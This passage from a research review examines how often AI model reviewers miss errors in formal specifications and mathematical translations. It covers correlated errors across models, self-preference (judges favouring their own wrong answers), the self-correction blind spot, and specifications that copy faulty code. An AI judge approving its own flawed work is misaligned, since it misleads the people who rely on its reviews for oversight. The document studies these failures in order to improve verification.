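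*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) provides the evidence closest to specification review. Seven judges from seven developers decided whether 3,241 programs were correct without running them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.28, which made the seven votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right 82.4% of the time. It was wrong in 38% of 4–3 votes, compared with 14% of votes where at least five judges agreed. But close votes were much less common, so nearly two-thirds of the panel's errors came from verdicts that at least five judges supported, and a person who reviewed only the close votes would miss those errors.

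Shu also found that the effective number of votes is a poor guide to whether another source of evidence is worth adding. Replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests barely changed that number but raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average. The entire gain came from the 4–3 cases, the only ones where changing one vote could change the verdict.

### Errors in the same direction

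Forecasts and estimates can show whether models err in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models, each from a different developer, behave almost like a single forecaster.

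The figures are less striking than they look. Spiro defines a forecast's error as p − o, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error therefore includes the same outcome, which makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is:

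(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

So two forecasters who know nothing would look about as similar as these models. Spiro compares the results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from another study. A fair comparison would need the same questions and formula. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

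Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) offer a cleaner test in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 fairly small open-weight models (at most 72 billion parameters) for rough estimates of quantities and measured the errors in powers of ten. These errors also share a term, the true answer, but the researchers report a version that removes this term by removing the linear relationship between error and true size. The models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, so the models tended to be too high or too low on the same questions.

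Averaging 30 answers from one of these models reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. In a review loop, the author and reviewer could likewise converge on an answer without getting closer to the right one.

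### Does it matter who made the model?

The table below gives average error correlations from four of these studies. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tasks and definitions of error differ.

| Study | Task | Same model | Same developer, different model | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | Checking product facts | 0.53 | – | 0.34 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 0.91 | – | 0.59 |
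| Kohli | Comparing sentences | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Shu | Checking code | – | – | 0.28 |

The figures 0.53 and 0.34 are the two middle values of φ in the previous section's first table. Scarinci and colleagues describe 0.53 as the correlation within a family, but they used only one model from each family, with three prompts. The figure therefore applies to a new session of the same model with different instructions, not to different models in the same family.

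Using different models helped in that study. Three judges from three developers were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The study may understate how many errors the judges share, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when a majority of judges agreed with them. An error shared by the label and the judges would usually go unnoticed.

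Less evidence is available on siblings. Kohli's panel had only two pairs from the same developer, and their correlation was just 0.047 higher than that of the other pairs. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. On a task that involved choosing the better of two responses, the gap between siblings and other pairs was larger, at 0.109. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish siblings from other pairs. (Their 0.59 in the table covers all pairs of different models, including siblings.)

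*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published study, grouped models by the questions they failed on and compared those groups with a grouping by developer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the score was 0.012 for 127 models from six families and −0.071 for a new panel of ten models.

Some models in the same family are nearly the same model, though. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the two most similar pairs among 24 models were successive releases, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that reads images and a text-only Llama model related to the one it was built on gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. They also found more than 99.8% agreement between a Google model and one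 from the company Writer, although the two have no publicly known connection.

The evidence suggests that shared mistakes are most likely when the same model, or two close versions of it, fills both roles. For other pairs of models, having the same developer is a weak predictor of how similar their errors will be.

### Hard questions or shared misconceptions?

Since uneven difficulty alone can correlate errors, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from shared misconceptions.

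Zinner attributes most of the overlap to question difficulty. In a dataset of 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score was 0.498. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a right answer from the language model's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After subtracting these predictions, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018. In a new panel of ten models answering 1,500 new questions, the remaining correlation was small but positive, at 0.068.

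CAPA and the remaining correlation are different measures, so the drop from 0.498 to −0.018 is not a like-for-like comparison. Only about 4% of the possible pairs shared enough questions to be included, and outsiders cannot repeat the whole analysis from the published data.

Ali reached a similar conclusion with 24 models and 500 questions. After allowing for one general skill and the difficulty of each question, only a marginal pattern of shared errors remained, linked to the two near-duplicate pairs and to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that chose option A in 81% of its answers. Such a preference can look like shared knowledge because the model does well on every question whose right answer is A. To limit this effect, Ali reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements.

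Kohli, by contrast, found that difficulty explains little. He divided the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then simulated judges whose errors were independent within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real one. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and a fully independent one, or 13.5% when he used ten groups. In another test, he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. The remaining 0.060 is the part that difficulty, measured this way, can explain.

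Much of the conflict comes from how the researchers measure difficulty. Suppose ten equally able models have to find the median of a list, and eight of them return the midpoint instead. People find the question easy and agree on the answer, so Kohli's method would rate it as easy and count the eight failures as shared error. Zinner's method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it would rate the question as hard, with an expected failure rate of 80%, and attribute the failures to difficulty rather than to a shared misconception.

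If eight of ten models fail a question with an expected failure rate of 0.8, each failure is 0.2 above expectation and each success is 0.8 below it, so these remainders add up to zero. When the difficulty of every question is fitted to the same models' answers, the remainders roughly cancel on every question, and the average correlation between models ends up close to zero or slightly negative. This would happen whether the eight models shared a misconception or simply found the question hard, so a result near zero cannot rule out misconceptions that most models share.

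Misconceptions confined to one family are easier to detect, because its members fail together on questions that other models get right. Zinner found that the failure groups do not match developers, which is evidence against such misconceptions being common. Ali's test would also detect a large division between families, but it can miss smaller ones. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

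Kohli's method probably underestimates how much of the shared error is explained by difficulty, while Zinner's probably overestimates it. Kohli relies on human disagreement, which is a better measure of ambiguity than of how hard a question is for a model. A long calculation may be clear to people, but most models may still get it wrong, and Kohli's method would then treat ordinary difficulty as unexplained shared error. Three or even ten groups are also too coarse to capture all the variation between questions.

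Which wrong answers the models choose also helps show whether they share a misconception. If a question is merely hard, wrong answers should be fairly scattered, whereas a shared misconception should concentrate them on one option. The results on HELM and Colombian law show considerable concentration. Kohli's panel was also biased towards "contradiction", which made up about half of the mistaken labels on the pairs that all nine judges got wrong but was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

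Models can pick the same wrong answer without having learned something false from shared training text. A well-written wrong option can mislead both people and models, and a faulty answer key can make a shared right answer look like a shared mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged possible errors in 5.5% of their answer key, too few to explain most of the overlap, but they could not separate the effect of shared training text from that of the questions themselves. Giving the same questions to people who did not help set the answer key would help. If most models but few people choose a wrong answer, a misconception acquired in training becomes a more likely explanation.

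The cause of a mistake affects which remedy will work. A model from another family can catch a misconception specific to the family that wrote the specification. It will probably miss a misconception that nearly all models share, but a person may catch that easily.

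## Why would a model accept an error that it made itself?

A model that reviews its own draft may approve an error for any of four reasons. It may misread the requirement the same way again, or favour text that resembles its own. It may know enough to spot the error but fail to use that knowledge. Or something else in its context, such as faulty code, may lead it to the wrong reading. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Only the evidence on faulty code comes from formal specifications. The rest comes from maths problems, quizzes, summaries, medical answers and ordinary code.

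### The same misreading twice

Suppose a requirement reads "a rating is valid if it is between 1 and 10". The customer means to include 1 and 10, but the author model takes "between" to exclude them and writes this Dafny contract:

```
method is_valid(r: int) returns (ok: bool)   // a rating r goes in, true or false comes out
  ensures ok <==> 1 < r < 10                 // postcondition: ok is true exactly when r is 2 to 9
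```

To review the contract, a model has to work out which ratings the requirement allows and compare them with the postcondition. If it also reads "between" as exclusive, it derives a range of 2 to 9, which matches the postcondition, and approves the contract. Telling it to check the boundaries does not help, because they match the ones it derived. If it writes test cases, it will list 10 as an invalid rating, and the contract will pass.

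If reviewing involves solving the task again, models that solve a task well should also judge answers to it well. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025). Eleven models answered questions in maths, general knowledge and programming, then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On pairs where exactly one answer was right, the models' accuracy at solving correlated with their accuracy at judging, with coefficients between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the subject. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a stronger model could be better at both for other reasons.

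Ambiguous requirements give two models more chances to make the same wrong guess. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had models audit 110 faulty Python functions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Across 20 readings, several auditor models never flagged 57 of them. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the task description did not settle which answer the hidden tests expected. The raters worked after the results were in, and one was the agent that had run the study, so the figure is only suggestive. In a small follow-up on 32 selected cases, adding the missing rule to the description raised the share of correctly diagnosed faults by 28 percentage points.

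### Deserved and undeserved preference

Research on self-preference, the tendency of a model judge to rate its own text above equally good text by others, began with subjective tasks. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) asked models to compare news summaries and to identify which ones they had written. Fine-tuning models to recognize their own text better or worse changed the strength of the preference in proportion. According to a post of the same title, GPT-4 was the best at recognizing its own summaries, while Llama 2 could not tell its own from GPT-4's.

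A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is right. Chen and colleagues therefore used questions with known answers to separate justified preference from harmful preference, in which a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. On pairs of maths answers where exactly one was right, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong. It could still look reliable, because when the model chose its own answer, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

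Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose it is right in 95 of 100 such pairs and picks its own answer in all 95, as well as in about four of the five pairs where it is wrong. The model then picks its own answer 99 times and is right in 95 of them, but it catches only one of its five errors.

The 86% does not prove favouritism, since a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much the judge's preference fell. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 was about 20 percentage points less likely to favour its own inferior summary than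 another model's.

Some larger models still preferred their own errors. In the new experiment, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong maths answers an average probability of 54% of being the better answer, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, though this comparison used only 20 problems. Even that gap need not be favouritism, because a judge with a misconception will agree with a wrong answer based on the same misconception but not with one that is wrong for a different reason.

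Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, using only answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. Eight of the 11 judges then showed no preference for their own version. The other three, all large models, favoured theirs by 8 to 13 points. Their preference is better evidence of real self-preference, although they may have found their own reasoning more convincing without recognizing it as their own.

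The control also shows that some judges may only be guessing. Qwen2.5-3B gave its own wrong answers about a 50% probability of being correct in all three subjects, which is what guessing would produce. The larger Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 68% on general knowledge, which is above chance.

### Judging one requirement at a time

Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers, but a specification reviewer usually checks one draft against a list of conditions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a task closer to this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems, then judged whether each program would pass particular tests. Among the tests that a program failed, the researchers counted how often the judge marked them as passed.

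GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own code as about code by unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median across the 12 judges was about 1.4, and one large Qwen model was slightly less likely to make the mistake about its own code. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely made the mistake; 97% of its verdicts were correct.

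Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models' errors are simply harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest group. So general difficulty does not explain the gap. A misconception specific to GPT-5 could, because the same misconception would make its code fail a test and lead GPT-5 to predict that the code will pass.

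A second experiment somewhat supports that explanation. The judges checked simple writing instructions, such as a ban on commas, which leave little room for misunderstanding. Favouritism should appear there too, but most ratios were close to 1, and only two judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own text. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

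Self-preference persists in more recent models on open-ended tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own too high, by 1.22 places on average. The size of the effect depends on the measure. One GPT model placed its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' but had the lowest self-preference of the eight when measured by scores instead of ranks.

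Researchers disagree about what triggers the preference. Some of the work surveyed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces it to familiarity, with judges giving higher scores to text they can easily predict. Pombal and colleagues found a closer link with a judge's ability to recognize its own text. The difference matters for siblings because a model may easily predict a sibling's text without mistaking it for its own.

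The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own errors less when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least when trained to reason at length. With the control for other models' errors, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and some Qwen models became more biased. On the writing instructions, Pombal and colleagues saw no improvement from greater reasoning effort.

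### Knowledge that goes unused

A model can also overlook an error that it is able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing a wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The question and the error were identical in both cases, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it to its own reply.

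Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On the easiest questions, such as "what is 1 + 1?", Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Across three sets of questions, ranging from these to multi-step maths, 14 models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

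Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers contain almost no passages where a writer notices and corrects a mistake, while the long reasoning traces used to train newer models often contain dozens. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

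Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning switched off and 89% with it switched on. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this cause probably matters less than the 64.5% suggests. The blind spot could return if a pipeline switches reasoning off to save money.

The experiment also differs from a real review. A reviewer in the same session usually gets a new message asking it to check a finished draft, whereas Tsui's models were halfway through a reply, and most of the inserted errors were not their own. When Tsui took errors that small models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. The failures may reflect missing knowledge or a repeated misreading, although a model that noticed the error but then gave another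 wrong answer also counted as a failure. For these models, at least, presenting an error as someone else's would help in only a small share of reviews.

### The pull of faulty code

Models often write specifications for code that already exists. The code provides variable names, loops and other details that the verifier needs, but if the code is wrong, the specification may describe the mistake instead of the requirement.

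*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* measured this with 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received each program and its requirement and wrote a specification, without being told that the program was wrong. Since the code was faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

Suppose the requirement is now "1 to 10 inclusive", but the code accepts only 2 to 9. A faithful specification allows 1 to 10, and the verifier reports that the code violates it. A specification that allows 2 to 9 copies the code's error, so verification succeeds. The study calls such a specification misled. Verification also succeeds if the specification requires only that the result be true or false, but in that case the specification is too weak.

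The table shows what happened to the specifications that the checking tool could read.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable specifications | 727 | 490 | 513 |
| Verification failed, as it should | 95% | 83% | 87% |
| Failed, and faithful to the requirement | 32% | 45% | 43% |
| Failed, but wrong | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Passed because misled by the code | 4% | 10% | 7% |
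| Passed because too weak | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Could not be classified | 42% | 17% | 23% |

Verification nearly always failed, but often for the wrong reason, so a failed proof was weak evidence that the specification was faithful. The researchers categorized each specification by running it on up to 40 test cases, and these categories agreed only moderately with human judgments. Many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complicated for this method, so the model's 32% figure may be too low.

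Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, and the count of misled ones is probably too low. A specification counts as misled only if verification succeeds, but the verifier often fails to complete a proof even when nothing is wrong. On correct programs, it verified only 31% of the readable specifications. Many specifications that copied a fault must therefore have failed verification too, and some may be among the 21% classified as wrong.

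The models could often tell that the code was faulty when they checked it another way. The study also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what the program does at each step and then judges whether it meets the requirement. With this method, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted only 6% of 357 faulty programs. The method used over four times as much text as writing a specification, and GPT-5.5 may have rejected some programs for bad reasons. Still, the result suggests that GPT-5.5 understood many of the requirements that it failed to specify faithfully.

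In one test, having the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the code raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680. Further rounds of revision, guided by the verifier and a model judge, raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it. The models could always see the faulty code when they wrote the final specification, so the study did not test what would happen if the code stayed hidden.

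Hiding the code from the author reduced the share of specifications that the verifier could prove on correct programs from 18% to 9%. Without the code, the author worked from the requirement and the function's name and types. A reviewer who only compares meanings does not need the details that a proof requires, so hiding the code from the reviewer should do less harm. The study tested only authors, but faulty code could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

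### Which causes a fresh session can remove

The table below sorts the four causes by remedy. The entries are predictions from how each cause works, not measured results.

| Cause | Fresh session with the same model | Hiding the code and the author's reasoning | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same misreading | Remains | Remains | Goes only if the new model reads the requirement differently |
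| Preference for its own text | Remains if the draft still looks familiar | Remains | Should go, though a sibling's text may still seem familiar |
| Unused knowledge | Should go | Remains if the model still treats the draft as its own | Should go |
| Pull of nearby material | Goes only if the new session leaves that material out | Should go | Remains if the new model sees the same material |

In a fresh session, the model receives the draft as outside input, which should remove the self-correction blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this as the reason separate sessions help, but does not measure the blind spot directly. The new session must also exclude the author's reasoning and any existing code, or the model will still tend to agree with them.

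Starting a fresh session or hiding who wrote the draft doesn't correct a misconception that the model has in every session. A fresh session helps only if the misreading was partly due to chance. If a model reads "between 1 and 10" as exclusive one time in five, it will probably read the phrase correctly in a new session and object to the draft. If it misreads the phrase nineteen times in twenty, it will almost certainly approve the error, even if it doesn't know who wrote the draft. Fixing this requires a reviewer with different training or a requirement that states whether 1 and 10 are included.

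## How many faulty specifications get past model reviewers?

Studies of specification review report two rates that are easy to confuse. The miss rate is the share of unfaithful specifications that the reviewer accepts, and the residual error rate is the share of accepted specifications that are unfaithful. If the author gets a fraction e of its specifications wrong, and the reviewer accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones, then:

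residual error rate = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

If a reviewer accepts 25% of unfaithful specifications and rejects 8% of faithful ones, the share of accepted specifications that are unfaithful also depends on the author's error rate. This share is 13% when the author is wrong 36% of the time, and 1.4% with the same reviewer when the author is wrong 5% of the time. Many audits measure only this residual rate, because people read only the specifications the reviewer accepted.

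### A model that judges its own specifications

Agarwal and colleagues measured both rates for a single model. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote Verus specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, and 527 of them compiled. In a separate prompt, the same model saw the problem, a few sample tests and the specification, and judged whether the specification was correct. The researchers compared its verdicts with the results of running each specification on hidden tests, more than 200 per problem on average. Many of these tests came from inputs contestants devised to break one another's programs.

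| | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The model missed 49 of 191 faulty specifications, or 26%. Its review was still useful, reducing the share of faulty specifications from 36% of those that compiled to 14% of those it accepted.

One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it allowed 3 and 6. Errors like this seldom came from an inability to solve the problem. Codex also wrote Python programs for 187 of the problems it specified wrongly, and 153 of those programs passed the tests. In most cases, then, the reviewer probably knew enough to recognize the error.

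The true miss rate may be higher than 26%, because some of the 310 specifications in the top left cell may contain errors that the tests did not detect. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), only 63% of the Verus specifications that passed its tests were proved equivalent to a reference specification. But a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ, and the references have faults too. Of 61 references the researchers picked out for inspection, 36 looked defective.

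Data published by Agarwal and colleagues also show how often author models fail on the same problems. Codex attempted the whole set three times and failed on 42% to 44% of the problems each time. If the failures were independent, Codex would have failed all three attempts on about 47 problems, but it did so on 142. Failures also overlapped across models from different developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 all failed on 95 problems, compared with 27 expected under independence.

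Uneven problem difficulty explains some of these shared failures, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. Codex's success rate fell from 73% on the easiest problems to 27% on the hardest. The counts also include specifications that did not compile, and two failures on the same problem may have different causes. The counts therefore show that specification authors tend to fail on the same problems, but not that they share misconceptions.

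### Errors that survive tests, a judge and a proof

In *AuXSpec*, Wang and colleagues placed more checks between the model that writes a specification and the user. Kimi-K3 writes Lean specifications from a plan by one DeepSeek model, and another DeepSeek model judges them. Each specification contains its postcondition twice. The declarative version defines a correct answer, and the executable version is a check that Lean can run on a given answer. Tests run on the executable version, so a specification can pass them all even if its declarative version is wrong.

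To close that gap, the researchers had AI agents try to prove, for all 3,037 problems, that the two versions agree on every valid input. These attempts exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the judge. In 19 of the 31, the error was in the declarative version.

One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then read 300 of the problems without help from a model. An error counted only if the researcher could supply a corrected file and a test case that exposed the error. The researcher found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the accompanying programs correct exposed one more faulty problem, bringing the total to 22 of 300 (7.3%).

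This total includes faulty programs as well as faulty specifications. The published counts imply that ten of the 22 problems had an error in the program and 12 had an error in the specification. Adding the two faulty specifications that only the equivalence proofs exposed gives the 14 mentioned earlier, or 4.7% of the 300. The tests and the judge had accepted all 14.

Nine of the 14 also passed an equivalence proof, because both versions shared the mistake. An invented error in a problem from the collection can show how this happens. The task is to decide whether a list contains a run of at least two neighbouring numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. The published specification correctly requires the run's end position to exceed its start position by at least two. If it required a difference of at least one instead, a single number would count as a run. For the list 23, 6, 9 and k = 6, the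 correct answer is no, but the altered specification requires yes, because 6 by itself is a multiple of 6.

The published file tests the postcondition on three inputs:

| List | k | Correct answer | Answer under the altered specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 23, 2, 6, 4, 7 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 23, 2, 6, 4, 7 | 13 | no | no |

The altered specification passes all three. It also passes the tests that offer a wrong answer, since these use the same lists with yes and no swapped. The equivalence proof succeeds too, because for this problem Lean derives the executable version from the declarative one, so any mistake in the declarative version carries over. Only a reader who compares the specification with the words "at least two" can find the error, and in the pipeline that reader is the model judge.

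The judge rejected the declarative postcondition of 112 of the 3,037 problems (3.7%). In the 300 problems that the researcher read, 11 accepted postconditions were wrong (also 3.7%). If those 300 are typical and every rejection was deserved, the judge caught about half of the wrong postconditions that reached it. If some rejections were mistaken, it caught fewer. This rough estimate may still be too high, because the tests on answers ran only after the judge's verdict on the declarative version and may have removed other errors that the judge had accepted.

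In two problems, the judge objected correctly, but the repair loop then introduced the error that the human reviewer later found. In another, the judge identified a defect but accepted it on a second reading. A loop that runs until the judge approves gives a persistent error several chances to pass.

Kimi-K3 and the judge come from different companies, so using a reviewer from another model family did not prevent these errors. But the planner and the judge belong to the same family and may misread the same things, and the published counts do not separate errors that began in the plan from errors that Kimi-K3 introduced.

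The errors were not concentrated in hard problems. In the preconditions and postconditions, the reviewer confirmed six errors across the 72 easy problems, six across the 155 medium ones and one across the 73 hard ones. These numbers are small, and the difficulty labels describe how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard it is to state.

Some omissions had a simpler cause than shared training. For example, experts found missing input restrictions in specifications from the models Wang and colleagues had trained. The judge was instructed to leave such restrictions to the precondition, but no judge then compared the precondition with the requirement. A reviewer from any family could have missed these errors under the same instructions. The judge's verdict was also part of the training reward, so training pushed the models to improve what the judge examined and did little for what it ignored.

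### Translations between formal languages

A model can also write a specification by translating an existing one. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications, many of which models translated between Dafny, Verus and Lean. A model judge compared each translation with its source, mainly to catch translations that made the task trivial. For each combination of language and source, the researchers then read five randomly chosen programs that had passed verification, at most 125 in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

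One of the poor specifications printed in the paper has the kind of fault the judge was supposed to catch. The Dafny source used several helper functions without defining them. The Verus translation filled the gaps with placeholders, including a function that returns the word "dummy" for any text, and its precondition accepts every input.

The combined 24% is not the judge's residual error rate, because the researchers read only specifications that a program had met. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so the sample probably contains too many of them. Some of the weak ones also came from human authors. One from the CLEVER benchmark was meant to make a program sort a list and remove duplicates. It requires that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output meets this condition because both halves are false for every number, and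 a model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. A judge that compares a translation with this source can correctly report a match and still miss the error.

### Two judges for mathematical statements

Translating a theorem into Lean raises the same problem of faithfulness as writing a specification. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements, and 198 of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each graded these from 0 to 10, and the 131 that both graded 9 or higher counted as accepted.

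An expert read a random sample of 70 accepted translations and confirmed that 67 were correct, a residual error rate of 4.3%. Three reviewers who could not see the grades read all 67 rejected translations, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. If the 4.3% rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about six of them were wrong, so the judges caught 54 of roughly 60 errors and missed about one in ten. Given the size of the expert's sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 22%.

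This is better than Codex's 26%, although GPT-5.2 was again judging its own work. The two judges rejected about 9% of the faithful translations, close to Codex's 8%, so greater strictness does not explain the difference. The errors may have been more obvious. In one translation, a condition about loops in the complex plane became one that is always true, and both judges gave the translation a 4.

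Adding Gemini rarely changed the verdict. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues caution that this agreement is not independent confirmation.

In at least one case, the model from the same family as the translator was the better reviewer. The textbook statement was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave its own agent's translation a 6, while Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave it a 10.

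The same judges graded translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, and accepted 46. Human reviewers confirmed 44 of these, so the residual error rate was again about 4%. But Aristotle made far fewer errors than the GPT-5.2 agent, with only six of its compiled translations wrong, and the judges missed two of the six. One of those two errors is debatable, because the reviewers disagreed over whether a property that Lean supplies automatically counts as stated.

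*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, used the same four textbooks and a similar agent. An expert checked 138 translations that both judges had accepted and scored three of them below the threshold, a residual error rate of 2.2%. The expert gave these three between 5 and 7, while the judges had given them a 10. However, the expert had seen the judges' scores and gave the same score in 115 cases. People who see a score first tend to stay close to it, so 2.2% is probably too low.

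Newer models make fewer translation errors, so a judge's rejection is weaker evidence of an error. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 also judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% of those GPT-5.2 wrote without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 compiled translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and attributed only four of the rejections to real translation errors. GPT-5.2 had graded some essentially identical translations very differently, in one case 10 and 2. The researchers did not review the GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so its miss rate on them is unknown.

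### When the answer key contains the same errors

People supplied the labels in the audits of mathematical statements, and a model judge may miss the same errors they do. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for checking this. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged 300 Lean statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent with the original mathematics, and missed 27 of those 150 (18%). Zhao and colleagues then rechecked all 300 against a single standard, changing 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent" and none the other way.

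Under the new labels, the model's miss rate doubled to 36%. The published rates imply that it missed 48 (86%) of the 56 errors that the original experts had missed.

| | Errors | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the original experts | 150 | 27 (18%) |
| Added when the researchers checked again | 56 | 48 (86%) |

The second check may have applied a stricter standard, in which case some of the 56 are disagreements over what counts as an error. Its results also favoured the method that Zhao and colleagues were proposing, in which the same model compares a statement with its source piece by piece. That method missed about 46 errors in all. Even so, the difference between 18% and 86% suggests that audits based on one expert's reading can substantially understate a judge's miss rate, because errors that are hard for people to see can be hard for models too.

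### Specifications of open-ended behaviour

The Model Spec is a long document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. It is written in ordinary language, not as a formal specification, so no verifier or test suite can settle whether it is right. OpenAI uses it to guide training and evaluation, so an error in it can affect many models.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked only for pairs of rules that conflict. Their tool, VeriSpec, divides the document into 405 rules, groups those on related topics and gives each group to Claude Opus 5. To report a conflict, the model must describe a situation in which both rules apply and explain why no response can satisfy both, even given the document's examples and exceptions.

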